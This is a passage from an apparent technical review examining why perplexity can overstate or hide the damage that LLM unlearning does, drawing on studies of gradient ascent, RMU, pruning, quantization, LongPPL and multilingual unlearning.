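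In the 125-million-parameter model, perplexity rose 32-fold on the Pile and 52-fold on WikiText. Dialogue F1 dropped from 9.4 to 2.6, and one run scored 0.0. The average across the nine tasks fell only from 43.4% to 39.9%, partly because many of the small model's scores started not far above chance. The rise in perplexity reflected real damage to this model, which the task average badly understated. Jang and colleagues published one perplexity for each model and stage, so readers can't check whether the runs with the worst dialogue also had the highest perplexity.

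### Random words and repeated words

As a baseline, Jang and colleagues also flattened models on purpose, using enough of Majmudar and colleagues' uniform mixing to stop the models from reciting the forget set. Combined with sampling, this lowered dialogue F1 to 7.3, 7.1 and 6.9 in the three models, from smallest to largest. Flattening can therefore harm a model's writing. Gradient ascent did far less harm in the 2.7-billion-parameter model, where F1 was 11.1, which suggests that it had flattened the model less or in a different way.

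A later comparison in *UNDIAL* (Dong, Lin and colleagues, 2024) shows how different the results can be. They applied several methods to the 125-million-parameter GPT-Neo and had each resulting model continue 5,000 excerpts from WikiText. At the settings in the second and third rows below, uniform mixing and gradient ascent had both reduced extraction to a little under half its original level. MAUVE measures how closely the generated text resembles human writing, so higher is better. The repetition score is higher when the text repeats the same short sequences of words.

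| Method | MAUVE | Repetition | Perplexity of generated text | Six-task average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.718 | 0.035 | 17.2 | 50.3 |
| Uniform mixing | 0.522 | 0.002 | 76.4 | 47.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.119 | 0.163 | 10.5 | 48.9 |
| Gradient ascent, strongest setting | 0.004 | 0.990 | 3.4 | 40.4 |

The perplexity in this table is measured on text the models wrote, so a low value means that the text was predictable, which is not a sign of quality if the model repeats itself. Uniform mixing scattered random words through the text and made it less predictable. Gradient ascent made it more predictable, and at the strongest setting the output was almost pure repetition. If gradient ascent had only flattened the probabilities, its output would have looked like that of uniform mixing or, with greedy decoding, like that of the original model. Task accuracy reflected little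 of this change in the text. At the weaker setting, gradient ascent removed most of the model's MAUVE score but lowered task accuracy by only 1.4 points.

Other examples support this. Jang and colleagues gave the 1.3-billion-parameter model the first half of a blog page it had unlearned, and its greedy continuation repeated the phrase "I've been working on it for a while now". *Learn while Unlearn* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) shows a model unlearned with the same method answering a question about Harry Potter by repeating "and I have a Harry Potter".

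Repetition might explain the strange gains on LAMBADA. The missing last word has often occurred earlier in the passage, so a model more prone to repeat what it has read could do better there and worse in conversation. This is a guess, but it fits the individual runs. Among the five runs of the 1.3-billion-parameter model, the one with the best LAMBADA score, 67.5%, had the worst dialogue score, 5.8, and the one with the worst LAMBADA score had the best dialogue score. *Protecting Privacy Through Approximating Optimal Parameters for Sequence Unlearning in Language Models* (2024) also applied gradient ascent to a GPT-Neo model. On one forget set, LAMBADA accuracy rose from 57.2% to 67.1%, while all four dialogue scores fell.

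### Flattening first, sharpening later

Gradient ascent may well both flatten and sharpen a model's distribution, at different stages. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability. It is the log loss one would expect if the next token followed the model's probabilities, and it is highest for a uniform distribution. Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens with probabilities 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, and the first is the memorised token to be forgotten. The entropy is 0.38 nats. Once unlearning has lowered the first token to 0.45 and the other two have grown in proportion, the entropy is 0.96 and the distribution is flatter. If unlearning continues until the first token is at 0.001, the second has about 0.80 and the entropy falls to 0.51, because the distribution is now concentrated on the second token.

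*A Gradient Perspective on RLVR Stability and Winner Advantage Policy Optimization* (2026) proves part of this for single training steps in reinforcement learning. To a first approximation, a small step that makes the most probable token less likely never lowers entropy. In experiments with Qwen3-4B, suppressing likely tokens raised entropy and suppressing unlikely ones lowered it. The squeezing effect from *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* strengthens the second stage, since most of the freed probability goes to the token that is already most probable.

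Before unlearning, the model ranks nearly every correct token in a memorised passage first, so the early steps of unlearning should flatten its predictions on that passage. Later steps act on tokens that have become improbable and should sharpen the predictions. The conjecture therefore fits a lightly unlearned model better than one that has started repeating itself. The theory describes only the tokens that training acts on. Unlearning affects held-out text indirectly, through the weights it shares with the forget set, and predictions on that text may flatten or sharpen at a different time.

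### Refitting one temperature

If flattening caused the increase in perplexity, it should be possible to undo it without any retraining. Temperature scaling divides every logit $z$ by the same positive number $\tau$, the temperature, before the softmax:

$$p_\tau(x) = \frac{e^{z_x/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}$$

A temperature above 1 flattens the distribution and one below 1 sharpens it, but neither changes how the tokens rank. The test would be to find the temperature that minimizes the unlearned model's log loss on one part of the held-out text, then measure its perplexity on another part at that temperature. The same should be done for the original model, so that the two are compared at their best temperatures.

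Suppose three tokens occur 70%, 20% and 10% of the time and the original model predicts exactly this, giving a perplexity of 2.23. If unlearning has the same effect as a temperature of 2, the probabilities become 52%, 28% and 20%, and the perplexity rises to 2.39. Fitting a new temperature gives 0.5, which restores the original probabilities and perplexity. If unlearning instead swaps the first two tokens, the model predicts 20%, 70% and 10%. The perplexity is then 4.17, and no temperature can bring it below 3, the value for blind guessing among three tokens. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) notes more generally that temperature only flattens or sharpens a model's existing distribution and cannot move probability to outputs the model ranks low.

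A real result would probably lie between these cases. The part of the increase that disappears after refitting the temperature would be due to a general loss of confidence. The rest would need another explanation, such as uniform mixing, which a single temperature can't fully reverse because mixing raises all improbable tokens to about the same probability. It would make sense to fit a mixing weight too before attributing what remains to lost knowledge.

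According to *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026), a temperature fitted to one dataset carries over poorly to others, so WikiText and the Pile would each need their own. Flattening the probabilities raises perplexity when they were about right to begin with, but can lower it when the model was overconfident. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) reports that language models are reasonably well calibrated after pretraining, meaning that their probabilities roughly match how often the tokens occur, but that reinforcement learning and chain-of-thought reasoning can make calibration worse. GPT-Neo had only been pretrained, so it is a good subject for the test. A modern reasoning model might need a temperature far from 1 even before unlearning.

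No published study appears to have measured an unlearned model's perplexity again after refitting its temperature. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) comes closest. For Qwen3.5-27B, the fitted temperature was 1.6, which reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.144 to 0.062. For Gemma4-31B-Base, it was 1.3, which hardly changed the gap. However, the study fitted both temperatures to the probabilities of answers to factual questions, to measure the models' confidence in certain facts rather than to explain a change in perplexity. Outside unlearning, *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2024) corrected calibration that had worsened through training on human feedback. It predicted a separate temperature for every token because the size of the error varied between tokens. Unlearning could well have similarly uneven effects,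 in which case a single temperature would correct only part of the flattening.

A more direct test of whether the greedy choices stayed the same would be to run the original and the unlearned model over the same held-out text and count how often their top tokens differ. This takes one pass with each model. Repeating the experiment with newer methods would also be useful, because plain gradient ascent is no longer a serious option. *Crossing the Margin Cliff* (2026) left it out of a comparison of 14 methods because it ruins a model within tens of steps. Researchers found lower top logits after RMU, which could be a sign of flattening, but they used questions about hazardous topics, where RMU is supposed to disrupt the model.

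## How an average over tokens hides the loss of one ability

Perplexity can also err in the opposite direction, barely changing when a model loses an ability. This error is more dangerous for anyone who relies on perplexity to approve a model. It happens when the ability matters for only a few of the tokens in the text, or when the model improves enough at predicting other tokens to offset the loss.

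### Dilution

Suppose one sorts the tokens of a test text into types, such as digits that complete a sum, names, punctuation and everything else. If type $k$ makes up a share $s_k$ of the tokens, and unlearning changes the average loss on that type by $\Delta_k$, then

$$\Delta(\text{log loss}) = \sum_k s_k\,\Delta_k, \qquad \frac{\text{new perplexity}}{\text{old perplexity}} = e^{\Delta(\text{log loss})}$$

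The log loss is a plain average over tokens, so the effect of losing one ability can be calculated exactly. Suppose 0.5% of the tokens depend on arithmetic and the loss on each of them rises by 4 nats, which would lower a digit's probability from 0.90 to 0.016, for example. If nothing else changes, the average log loss rises by 0.005 × 4 = 0.02 nats, and a perplexity of 10 becomes 10.2. To double the original perplexity, the loss on each of these tokens would have to rise by 139 nats.

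Four nats is a high estimate, because a model that can't add usually still predicts that a digit comes next. If it assigns equal probability to the ten digits where it used to give the right one 0.95, the loss on that digit rises by only 2.25 nats, and perplexity goes from 10 to 10.11. The first rise on the Pile in the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo was 0.31 nats, yet its task and dialogue scores were almost unchanged. Any perplexity threshold loose enough to pass GPT-Neo would also have passed the model that can't add.

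Perplexity can rise very little when a model loses arithmetic ability, even if the test text is full of arithmetic. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) gave an edited model a word problem about sheep in three cities. It followed the same steps as the original model and got the correct intermediate results of 80 and 160, but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. The correct solution has about 70 tokens, and only one of them requires that last addition, since the closing sentence repeats the total. Suppose the edit lowered the probability of "260" from 0.95 to 0.20. The average log loss over the solution would rise by about 0.022 nats per token, which would increase perplexity by about 2%.

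### Gains that cancel losses

The rise of 0.02 nats in the example above would disappear if the other 99.5% of the tokens became just 2% more probable on average. This could easily happen when the model keeps training with a retain loss on text similar to the test text.

In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) studied how gains and losses cancel out in the accuracy of compressed models. The models were compressed mostly by quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits. They counted "flips", answers that change from right to wrong or from wrong to right. On MMLU, a benchmark of four-option questions from many subjects, an 8-bit version of Yi-6b chat had exactly the same accuracy as the original, 62.95%, but 3.62% of its answers had flipped, half in each direction. On GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems, 8-bit quantization lowered the accuracy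 of Llama2-70b by only 0.3 points but flipped 14.3% of the answers.

About as many answers improve as get worse, even though three of the four options in each question are wrong. Dutta and colleagues explain this by the gap in probability between a model's first and second choices. For Llama2-70b chat on MMLU, the gap averaged 0.758 when the answer was right and 0.434 when it was wrong, so a small disturbance changes wrong answers more easily. A 4-bit version of the model changed 5.0% of the right answers and 13.2% of the wrong ones. Accuracy fell by only 0.78 points, and their figures imply that about half of the changed wrong answers became right.

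The same thing happens to perplexity. When Dutta and colleagues compared a quantized Llama2-13b with the original on WikiText, token by token, the differences in log-probability were spread fairly evenly around zero for all four quantization schemes they plotted. The average was therefore almost unchanged, even though many individual predictions were not. To show how far this could go, they added random noise to the log-probabilities of Llama2-13b chat:

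| Standard deviation of the noise | Perplexity | Tokens ranked first correctly (%) | KL divergence from the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.70 | 61.3 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 5.70 | 58.2 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 5.70 | 42.5 | 1.86 |
| 5 | 5.70 | 21.5 | 5.67 |

The model wrote a one-stanza poem on request at the lower noise levels. At the highest level, it first added made-up remarks about a collection of haikus to the request.

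The constant perplexity in this table overstates the problem. After one adds noise $\varepsilon_v$ to the log-probability of every token $v$, the probabilities no longer add up to one. Rescaling them so that they do adds the term

$$\ln\sum_v p_v\,e^{\varepsilon_v}$$

to the loss at each position. For independent noise with mean zero, the average of this term is never negative, and at a standard deviation of 1 it lies between 0 and 0.5 nats. A model with properly scaled probabilities would therefore have a perplexity somewhere between 5.7 and 9.4 in the second row. Perplexity stays at exactly 5.70 only if one skips the rescaling. The scatter in the quantized models is better evidence of cancellation, because those differences came from real changes to the weights.

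Dutta and colleagues recommend reporting the KL divergence from the original model as well. At each position it is

$$D = \sum_v p_{\text{old}}(v)\,\ln\frac{p_{\text{old}}(v)}{p_{\text{new}}(v)}$$

which is zero if the two models agree and positive otherwise, so a change at one position can't offset a change at another. Take two positions with two candidate tokens each, where the first candidate is correct both times. The edit lowers its probability from 0.8 to 0.4 at one position and raises it from 0.4 to 0.8 at the other. Perplexity does not change and neither does accuracy, since one right answer has become wrong and one wrong answer right. The KL divergence averages 0.36 nats.

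On MMLU, KL divergence and flips had a rank correlation of 0.981 across models and quantization schemes. Flips were also somewhat related to the quality of longer answers. GPT-4, acting as judge, gave Llama2-70b chat 7.43 out of 10 in two-turn conversations and the 4-bit version 7.02. Some smaller models scored higher after quantization, which Dutta and colleagues attribute to noise in the judging. They describe flips as only a warning that behaviour has changed, which may or may not mean worse performance.

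The same caution applies to KL divergence after unlearning. It tests whether a model is intact in the strict sense of giving almost the same probabilities as before, so it also rises when the probabilities have merely become flatter. Dutta and colleagues computed it on the answer options of benchmark questions, where nearly every token matters. But when KL divergence is averaged over a folder of web pages, the contribution of the few arithmetic tokens shrinks by the same factor as it does for log loss.

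### A theorem about copying

A mathematical result from 2026 combines dilution with a property of the transformer, the network design behind nearly all large language models. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, consider a model that reads a string of zeros and ones and then has to write it out again. They assume that

- the model is a decoder-only transformer, which reads and writes text from left to right, and it encodes the positions of tokens in one of the usual ways;
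- it uses greedy decoding, and its log-probabilities can't fall below some fixed floor;
- there is an infinite string $\alpha$ of which the model copies every beginning correctly, giving each correct bit a probability above one half by a fixed margin.

Under these assumptions, for every long enough beginning of $\alpha$, there is another string of the same length that the model copies incorrectly but with almost the same log loss. If the model copies $\alpha$ with complete certainty, the log loss on the incorrectly copied strings approaches zero as they get longer.

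The proof relies on an earlier continuity theorem. If two long inputs differ in a small enough fraction of their positions and end in the same symbol, such a transformer makes nearly the same predictions for both. Flipping a single bit in a long prefix of $\alpha$ therefore barely changes the model's predictions, so it still outputs the original string and gets one bit of the copy wrong. The loss on that bit may be large, but it is bounded by the floor on the predicted probabilities and averaged over the whole string. With a floor of one in a million, the loss is at most 13.8 nats, or 0.0014 nats per token in a string of 10,000 tokens.

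Veličković and colleagues checked this on Gemma 3 4B, a general-purpose model, with strings of 0s and the same strings ending in a 1. As the strings grew longer, the log losses on the two kinds of string drew closer, while the probability of writing the final 1 fell sharply. The measurements were noisy, partly because the model sometimes predicted the end of the line too early.

The theorem shows that a model's perplexity on a long text, however low, doesn't guarantee that the model would get every part of such a text right. But the theorem is about one model on two inputs, whereas a check after unlearning compares two models on the same input. Because it holds for the original model as much as for the unlearned one, it can't show that unlearning adds failures of this kind. It also gives no estimate of how often they occur in ordinary text.

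The second half of the paper bears more directly on comparisons between models. It examines a yes-or-no task on which a model is right with frequency $a$ and always gives its chosen answer the same probability $c$, so that

$$\text{log loss} = -a\ln c-(1-a)\ln(1-c)$$

An underconfident model that is right 95% of the time with a confidence of 0.60 has a log loss of 0.53. If an edit lowers its accuracy to 85% and raises its confidence to 0.85, the log loss falls to 0.42. Perplexity improves from 1.70 to 1.53 although the model now makes three times as many mistakes. This happens because the model has become better calibrated while becoming less accurate, and it requires neither dilution nor cancellation between different kinds of token.

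Veličković and colleagues tested how often choosing a model by perplexity gives the wrong one in practice. They trained a small transformer to tell whether a string contains an odd number of ones, and saved a checkpoint every 100 steps. On strings of the lengths used in training, log loss and score had a correlation of −0.94. On strings of 128 bits, eight times the longest in training, the correlation was positive, and the best checkpoint had one of the worst perplexities. The study used checkpoints from ordinary training and included no edited models.

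### Edits that removed mathematics

Edited models call for experiments that remove an ability and also measure general text prediction. *Math Neurosurgery* (Christ, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) does both. It scored every weight by its absolute value times the strength of the activations that reach it, once on mathematics problems and once on other questions. It then set to zero the weights that ranked near the top for mathematics but not for the other questions. In a Llama model with about a billion weights, this removed only 1.5% to 1.8% of them.

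Christ and colleagues removed the weights most important for mathematics but spared those that other tasks needed. This destroyed nearly all of the model's ability to solve GSM8K problems, and performance collapsed on other mathematics benchmarks too. The pruned model could no longer produce a useful chain of steps for a word problem, but it still wrote coherent answers to questions about reading passages and general knowledge. Its scores on those questions fell by about as much as after removing the same number of weights at random. The five models they tested also mostly kept their performance on general language tasks, including WikiText. When the researchers did not spare the weights that other tasks needed, WikiText perplexity rose so much that they left the values off their charts. Perplexity was therefore useful for detecting the indiscriminate edit, but it largely missed the loss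 of mathematical ability after the selective one. Targeted unlearning also aims to be selective, though its methods do not pick out weights in this way.

In *Spectral Tail Interventions in Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026), Shihab, Akhter and colleagues deleted the strongest 1% of directions (those in which a matrix amplifies its input most) from the weight matrices of 9 to 12 layers. WikiText perplexity rose by only 0.05 to 0.22. For a model with a perplexity of 6, an increase of 0.22 would raise the average loss by less than 0.04 nats. Yet across four models and five reasoning benchmarks, the edited models kept only 42% to 89% of their original scores. Shihab and colleagues warn that the small change in perplexity does not prove that language ability was unchanged. Averaging over tokens is only part of the explanation, since several of the benchmarks require long written solutions, in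 which small errors can build up.

Merullo and colleagues, whose edited model got the sheep question wrong, were trying to stop a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model from reciting its training text, not to damage its arithmetic. Their edit uses the curvature of the loss, which is how sharply the loss rises when the weights move in a given direction. Averaged over many texts, curvature is high in directions that much of the text depends on and low in directions that matter only for a few passages. The edit removes the low-curvature directions from three layers and needs no forget set. They compared it with BalancedSubnet, an unlearning method that switches off individual weights to raise the loss on a forget set while keeping it low on a retain set. On held-out passages, nearly all of which the original model could recite, verbatim recitation fell to 3.4% after the curvature edit and to 6.0%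 after BalancedSubnet.

| Measure | Original | Curvature edit | BalancedSubnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, held-out Pile text | 19.04 | 22.84 | 23.59 |
| GSM8K (%) | 67.5 | 44.7 | 61.0 |
| Multi-step arithmetic (%) | 29.2 | 11.6 | 27.2 |
| PopQA, factual questions (%) | 80.7 | 59.8 | 77.9 |
| Boolean expressions (%) | 76.4 | 81.2 | 75.6 |
| Sports understanding (%) | 84.0 | 83.2 | 66.4 |
| BIG-Bench Hard, average of 27 tasks (%) | 49.9 | 47.5 | 46.3 |

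Perplexity rose by 20% after the curvature edit and by 24% after BalancedSubnet. These increases correctly indicated that both edits had changed the model, but not what each model had lost. The curvature edit lowered the GSM8K score by 22.8 points and BalancedSubnet lowered it by 6.5, although the curvature edit had the lower perplexity (22.84, against 23.59). That small difference in perplexity should not count for much, because Merullo and colleagues deliberately chose settings with similar perplexities. The large difference in arithmetic between two models with nearly equal perplexity is more informative.

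The average over the 27 tasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, is no better than perplexity here, because it also puts the two edits close together and in the same order. Merullo and colleagues also measured how closely each edited model kept the original model's ranking of the ten most probable tokens, where 1 means full agreement. BalancedSubnet scored 0.97 and the curvature edit 0.91. These scores are consistent with the curvature edit's larger losses in arithmetic and factual knowledge, but not with BalancedSubnet's larger loss in sports understanding.

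Perplexity can also rank models wrongly when the damage is severe. *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models* (2026) tested whether pruned models could still identify which of two people in a sentence receives an object, measured as the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one. After one edit, this difference was −2.475, the worst in the study, and perplexity on simple stories was 74.61. After another, perplexity was higher, at 140.10, but the difference was only −0.706. The unpruned model's perplexity was 11.54, so both edited models would have been rejected on perplexity alone, but the one with the lower perplexity did worse on this task.

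The loss of a broader ability is easier to see in overall perplexity. *Dissecting Language Models* (2024) describes pruning an OPT model with 6.7 billion weights to make it forget how to write code. When perplexity on code had risen 64-fold, perplexity on the Pile had doubled. These changes are increases in average loss of 4.16 and 0.69 nats per token, so code could account for the whole doubling if it made up a sixth of the tokens in the Pile test text. If it made up less, the pruning also harmed the prediction of other text.

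### Scoring only the tokens that matter

If averaging over all tokens hides the damage, one remedy is to average over fewer. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *What Is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-Context Language Modeling?*, developed this for models that read very long documents. Most words in a long report are predictable from the last page or so, and perplexity therefore says little about whether a model can use information from much earlier. Their measure, LongPPL, uses a reference model to find the exceptions. It scores each token twice, once with the full document as context and once with only the nearby text. In the version that *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (2026) gives, with 4,096 tokens of nearby text, the key tokens are

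$$\mathcal{K} = \{\,t : \ell_{\text{full}}(x_t) < 2 \ \text{ and }\ \ell_{\text{near}}(x_t)-\ell_{\text{full}}(x_t) > 2\,\}$$

where $\ell$ is the reference model's loss in nats. The first condition leaves out tokens that are hard to predict in any case, and the second keeps those that become much harder without the distant text. The perplexity of the model under test is then

$$\text{LongPPL} = \exp\Big(\frac{1}{|\mathcal{K}|}\sum_{t\in\mathcal{K}}\ell_{\text{model}}(x_t)\Big)$$

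In 10,000 government reports of about 32,750 tokens each, 1.42% of the tokens met both conditions for a key token. If the reference model lost all access to distant text, its loss on every key token would, by definition, rise by more than 2 nats. A rise of just over 2 nats on these tokens would add only 0.028 nats to the ordinary log loss and raise perplexity by 3%, but it would multiply LongPPL by more than seven.

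Fang and colleagues found that this kind of contrast could identify the tokens that contain the answer to a question with up to 98.2% accuracy. *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025) reports that LongPPL correlates robustly with scores on long-document tasks, while ordinary perplexity does not. *Cracks in the Foundation* (2026) likewise found that neither pretraining loss nor the loss in later training on long texts correlated well with long-document ability.

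Scoring only selected tokens also lets us compare a model with guessing. *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage* (2026) gave Llama-2-7B arithmetic problems in contexts of 16,384 tokens, four times the length it was trained for. A standard adjustment to how the model encodes positions lowered overall perplexity from over 100 to 15.4. But perplexity on the answer tokens alone was about 16, worse than the 10 that guessing evenly among ten digits would give.

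The tokens selected for a perplexity measure have to suit the ability being tested. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) compared styles of reasoning chain on Gemma-3 4B and found a rank correlation of 0.82 with ordinary perplexity, but only 0.60 and 0.62 with two versions of LongPPL, which is designed to detect the use of distant text. The chains were short, so that design offered little benefit. Measures based on few tokens are also unreliable. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) skips documents with fewer than ten key tokens because their LongPPL is sometimes extremely large.

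The same contrast could be adapted to unlearning. To monitor arithmetic, for example, an evaluator could compare the original model with a copy from which Christ and colleagues' method had removed mathematics, and select the tokens that only the original predicts well. The loss on those tokens of the unlearned model being tested would show whether it had kept the ability. This test would favor the original model, because the evaluator chose tokens that it predicted well, partly by luck, and almost any change to the weights would raise the loss on some of them. The evaluator could estimate how much of the increase to expect from this effect alone by testing a randomly perturbed model with a similar overall perplexity. The evaluator would also need to select tokens separately for each ability, and would miss the loss of any ability without its own selection.

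## How the choice of test text decides what damage perplexity sees

Unlearning harms a model's predictions more on some text than on others, so the same unlearned model can look almost intact on one corpus and badly damaged on another. Much depends on how closely the test text resembles the retain set, which represents what unlearning is meant to preserve, and the forget set, which represents what it is meant to remove.

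### Testing on protected text

For RMU, Li and colleagues first collected separate retain sets for biology and computer security. They used WikiText instead because the method worked better when the retain set differed clearly in content from the forget set, and similar text risked teaching the model the hazardous knowledge again. Measuring an RMU model's perplexity on WikiText therefore tests it on the kind of text where the retain term limited changes to the model.

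Measuring perplexity on the retain set understates the damage from unlearning, because the retain loss tends to cancel whatever part of the weight change would harm that set. Suppose the retain set comes from WikiText, and forgetting alone would raise the log loss by 0.30 nats on both WikiText and medical articles. Suppose also that the gradients of these two losses have equal length and a cosine similarity of 0.4. Removing the component of the weight change that affects WikiText brings the rise there to zero, but on medical articles it removes only 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.12 nats and leaves 0.18. Perplexity is then unchanged on WikiText and 20% higher on medical articles. Testing on WikiText articles outside the retain set doesn't solve the problem, because they resemble the articles in it.

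But the protection can extend well beyond text that resembles the retain set. *RA$^2$* (2026), which also uses WikiText as retain text, cut the number of distinct examples from 500 to 25 while keeping the total number of presentations the same. Accuracy on MMLU was 56.6% with 500 examples and 56.0% with 25. MMLU questions don't resemble encyclopedia articles, and 25 passages can't cover their subjects, so WikiText seems to protect much general knowledge that it doesn't contain. It protects knowledge close to the target less well. The first version of Li and colleagues' method lowered Zephyr-7B's overall MMLU score by only 1.5 points, but a later test of RMU found accuracy near chance on the virology questions.

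A retain set closer to the unlearning target better protects knowledge near that target. *Which Retain Set Matters for LLM Unlearning?* (Chang, 2025), the source of the finding about similar sentence patterns in Ren and colleagues' survey, concludes that sentence structure may matter more than a shared subject or a link between the people described. *From Anchors to Supervision* (2026) tested the effect of closeness by replacing a retain set about topics near the target with general Wikipedia text. The average score on those nearby topics fell slightly, as expected, from 0.584 to 0.564 with one retain loss and from 0.616 to 0.603 with another.

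Benchmarks can make such protection look easier than it is. In TOFU, the retain set consists of questions about other invented authors, in the same style as the forget set. Ren and colleagues call this idealised, because a developer rarely knows in advance what users will want removed and so can't prepare such a closely matched retain set.

Independent test text is also becoming harder to find. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) builds its retain set from text near the target and general text such as WikiText. This is sensible for unlearning, but it means neither kind of text can serve as an independent check. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR)* (2025) cites a 0.1% increase in WikiText loss as evidence that general performance survived. For a model with a log loss of 2 nats, this would raise perplexity by only 0.2%. The figure would be stronger evidence for a method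 with no encyclopedia text in its retain set.

### Distance from the target

Even within WikiText, the measured damage depends on the choice of passages. *PREUNLEARN* (Su, Shah and Le, 2026) converted WikiText passages into embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings, and grouped them into ten topics. It drew ten forget sets of 50 passages each from every topic, then compared perplexity before and after unlearning each set at three levels: the forget set itself (L1), other passages on the same topic (L2) and passages from the other nine topics (L3).

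Gradient ascent, NPO and UNDIAL each raised perplexity most on L1 and least on L3, in both an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The size of the rise depended heavily on the method. On the forget set, gradient ascent multiplied the Qwen model's perplexity by almost 13, while NPO and UNDIAL multiplied perplexity by 1.05 to 1.65 across the two models.

To find out whether higher perplexity meant lost knowledge, Su and colleagues wrote multiple-choice questions from the passages and put them to the Llama model before and after gradient ascent:

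| Level | Perplexity, after ÷ before | Rise in log loss (nats) | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1, forget set | 4.97 | 1.60 | 61.4 | 52.1 | 9.3 |
| L2, same topic | 3.49 | 1.25 | 57.9 | 54.3 | 3.6 |
| L3, other topics | 2.31 | 0.84 | 59.0 | 56.2 | 2.9 |

The three levels rank in the same order by drop in accuracy as by rise in perplexity. This supports using perplexity to locate damage, provided that the text is divided by distance from the target. Su and colleagues stress that the check covers one model and one method and does not validate perplexity for unlearning in general. The two rankings of three levels would also match by chance one time in six, and the accuracy drops on L2 and L3 differ by only 0.7 points.

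Perplexity was a poorer guide to the amount of damage. Log loss rose 78% as much on L2 as on L1, but accuracy fell only 39% as much. On distant topics, perplexity more than doubled but accuracy fell by only 2.9 points, a mismatch like the one in GPT-Neo.

A single WikiText figure would largely miss the differences between levels. If a tenth of the test tokens came from L2 and the rest from L3, perplexity would rise about 2.4-fold, almost the same as on L3 alone. Su and colleagues instead divide the rise in log loss on a test set by the rise on the forget set:

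$$\rho = \frac{\ln(\text{perplexity after}/\text{perplexity before})\ \text{on the test set}}{\ln(\text{perplexity after}/\text{perplexity before})\ \text{on the forget set}}$$

A value of 0 means the damage stayed within the forget set, and 1 means the test set was damaged just as much. The values in the table give 0.78 for the same topic and 0.52 for other topics, so gradient ascent was not very targeted.

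Su and colleagues also trained simple statistical models to predict this ratio before any unlearning, using features such as passage length and the distance between the average embeddings of the two sets. That distance was the strongest single feature. On forget-set topics that the predictor had not seen, the best predictor for each combination of model and method explained between 53% and 87% of the variation. An evaluator could use such a predictor to choose test text where damage is likely, though it predicts changes in perplexity, not in task performance.

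### Other languages

Most unlearning studies measure perplexity only in English, which can miss damage in a multilingual model. Farashah, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Amnesia*, translated TOFU into nine other languages and trained Aya-Expanse 8B on all ten versions. They then unlearned two invented authors in one language at a time and measured perplexity on 500 sentences in each language from mC4, a multilingual collection of web text. The table gives five of their ten models:

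| Language of unlearning | Average rise in perplexity | Language with the largest rise | Largest rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.55 | Indonesian | 0.71 |
| French | 1.02 | Indonesian | 1.33 |
| Hindi | 1.25 | Farsi | 1.56 |
| Korean | 0.88 | Japanese | 1.09 |
| Farsi | 1.44 | Farsi | 2.57 |

In four of the ten models, perplexity rose most in a language other than the one used for unlearning. After unlearning in English, for example, it rose most on Indonesian text, so a test on English text alone would have shown a smaller rise. In a second experiment, Farashah and colleagues trained the model to stop choosing answers based on national stereotypes, and perplexity on Japanese text rose markedly whichever language they used for unlearning.

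The rises are absolute differences in perplexity, which makes them hard to compare between languages. A rise of 0.7 adds 0.13 nats to the log loss if perplexity started at 5, but only 0.03 nats if it started at 20. The starting value also depends on how the tokenizer splits text in each language. Part of the apparent difference between Indonesian and English may therefore come from the unit of measurement.

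Other measures of general performance give a different ranking. Farashah and colleagues computed a combined score from the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers about retained authors, real authors and world facts. With gradient difference, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set, unlearning in English lowered the English score from 0.58 to 0.52, the largest drop for any of the ten languages. Unlearning in Farsi lowered the English score only to 0.56. Averaged over all ten languages, the score fell by about 0.011 after unlearning in English and 0.004 after unlearning in Farsi. Perplexity on web text rose least on average after unlearning in English and most after unlearning in Farsi, so judging damage by perplexity would have wrongly suggested that unlearning in Farsi lowered this score more.

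Forgetting tended to spread more between languages with similar grammar. The correlation between syntactic distance and how well the forgotten answers survived in another language was 0.35 to 0.40, depending on the method, compared with 0.12 to 0.17 for differences in sound. Even a correlation of 0.40 accounts for only about a sixth of the variation, so an evaluator can't safely skip a language because its grammar differs from that of the forget set.

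### Harmless text that mentions the forgotten subject

Benchmarks for unlearning usually keep questions about the forget set apart from questions about everything else, and perplexity tests do much the same with text. Real prompts often mix the two. In *Position*, Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) replaced one wrong option in each MMLU question with "SARS-CoV-2", a term that appears often in the unlearning text for WMDP. The correct option was still there, but overall accuracy fell by 27% for Zephyr-7B after RMU, compared with 12% for the original model. On college biology, the drops were 20% and 2%. The drop in the original model shows that part of the effect had nothing to do with unlearning.

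Thaker and colleagues also combined two TOFU questions in one prompt, one about a forgotten author and one about a retained author. A model trained to refuse questions about forgotten authors refused to answer either question. In their example, ECO, which uses a classifier to detect prompts about the forget set, classified the whole prompt as harmless and answered both. Both methods had done well when the retained questions were asked alone. Gradient ascent was much more stable, although its scores on retained questions were lower to begin with.

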